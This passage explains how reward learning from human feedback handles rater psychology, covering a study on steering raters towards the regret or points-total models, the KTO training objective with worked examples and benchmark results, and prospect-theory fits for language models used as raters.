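Developers could change how they ask for labels instead of correcting them afterwards. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a simple driving game. Players lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. People learned these rewards, watched pairs of short clips and said which clip in each pair they preferred.

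Most reward-learning methods assume that people compare clips by adding up the points in each. People may instead judge by regret, meaning how far each move fell short of the best one available. A car that picks up a coin while driving away from the goal can earn more points than one that heads straight for the goal, but the second car has less regret. The reference point in regret is the best that could have happened. In one experiment, people with no special training followed the regret model more closely than people trained to add up points followed the points model.

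Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering people towards one model or the other:

- Displaying each clip's total or its regret made people's choices fit the corresponding model significantly better. There were 39 people in the first group, 43 in the second and 42 in a control group. This method is impractical outside an experiment, because a developer who could display the true rewards would not need to infer them.
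- Training people to calculate one of the two scores also worked, with 10 people in each group. When they moved on to a different game, the training still had a significant effect for totals but not for regret, which people found tiring to calculate.
- Rewording the question had a smaller effect, with nine people in each group. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people significantly towards totals, compared with "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect.

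Steering people towards a model did not always improve the reward that a program learned from their choices. In the first game, when the program assumed that people compared total points, choices from people trained to add up points led to worse results than choices from the control group.

The study did not address loss aversion or other kinds of irrationality, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think their methods might extend to them. For the cancelled flight, a developer could ask raters which answer leaves the passenger with more money. They should then subtract the fee, but the question leaves out any distress the fee would cause. The method is meant to change how people express their rewards without changing the rewards themselves.

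### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, uses prospect theory in a different way. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed it to train language models on single answers that someone has marked as good or bad, for instance with a thumbs up or down. It starts from a score for each answer:

r = log(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model)

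If training has doubled the probability of an answer, r is log 2, or 0.69. The reference point z is the average r over everything the model in training might write. In practice, the program estimates z by matching prompts with answers to other prompts. The training objective is to maximise the total value of the marked answers, where

value = λ_D · s(k · (r − z)) for a good answer

value = λ_U · s(k · (z − r)) for a bad answer

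and s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). The number k sets how quickly the curve flattens. Take a good answer with k = 1 and λ_D = 1. Before training, r and z are both 0 and the value is 0.5. If training doubles the answer's probability while z stays at 0, the value rises to 0.67. If z also rises to 0.69, because the model has drifted just as far on everything else, the value is still 0.5. The model therefore has to learn what makes this answer good, instead of just moving away from where it started.

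#### Why KTO does not correct for loss aversion

KTO uses the gain-loss function to define the language model's training objective and leaves the raters' labels as they are. If raters mark down answer A because it says "lose", KTO makes A less likely, and a higher λ_U would lower its probability further. A correction for loss aversion would instead have to work out that A was the better answer. The reference point z comes from the model's own probabilities, which raters never see, and could be far from the standard they have in mind.

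By default, KTO has no loss aversion, because λ_D and λ_U are both 1 and s is equally steep just above and just below the reference point. The two weights also depend on whether an answer was marked good or bad, not on whether it currently counts as a gain or a loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly use them to balance the data. If there are ten bad answers for each good one, for example, they recommend a λ_D of 10 to 15 and a λ_U of 1.

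Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested unequal weights on balanced data. When bad answers counted twice as much as good ones, a model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 53.5% to 47.0%, and its score on difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. Counting good answers twice as much as bad ones also lowered both scores. These tests measure correctness, so they do not show which weights would suit people best. The researchers suggest that extra weight on bad answers might help to prevent toxic output. They also say that the curve for how people value monetary gambles is almost certainly different from the curve for how they judge text.

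Ratings of single answers could still help a learner that tries to correct for reference points, because a thumbs up suggests that the answer met the rater's standard. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result, that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't affect comparisons but changes how far each answer is above or below a fixed reference point.

#### How well it works

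Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the standard method that trains on pairs without a separate reward model. KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and scored 13.5 percentage points higher on the school mathematics problems. Removing the reference point lowered KTO's score on those problems by 4 points, so the reference point is useful in training, regardless of how closely it resembles human psychology.

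Later comparisons are less favourable to KTO, though they mostly come from researchers with a rival method. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its method did better than KTO on a public dataset of ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. It also argues that KTO does not fully optimise its stated objective, because its updates treat some changing quantities as fixed. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, argue that KTO's estimate of the reference point often leads to poor performance, and they have the model learn a reference level during training instead.

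*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), a later paper co-written by KTO's lead author, adds probability weighting. It found that models trained with KTO and two other methods beat a strong model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often when they trained on their own fresh answers instead of a fixed collection. Modifying the methods to imitate how people distort probabilities closed this gap using the fixed collection. The modification takes its distortion curve from experiments with money, and it also updates the model used for comparison every few steps. Its success therefore need not come from any resemblance to how people read text, and it provides no evidence about raters' λ.

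### Language models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models to label answers, and Horter and colleagues use one to detect bias in other labels. These models may have reference points and loss aversion too. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 35 choices between lotteries, repeated each choice 256 times, and fitted prospect theory to the results. Their estimates of loss aversion, λ, ranged from 0.01, which means almost ignoring losses, to 4.0. An earlier study that gave people the same lotteries estimated 2.63.

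Prospect theory fitted the choices of two of the seven models so badly that their λ means little. For most of the others, λ changed when phrases such as "highly likely" replaced numerical probabilities, even though the experimenters had matched each phrase to the probability the model assigned to it. All seven models are old, and the experimenters had stopped them from calculating expected values, so current models may behave differently when they are free to reason. Choosing a lottery is also a different task from judging an answer to someone else's question. But if the same λ did apply when a model labelled answers, changing the labelling model could change the refund advice a chatbot learned to give.
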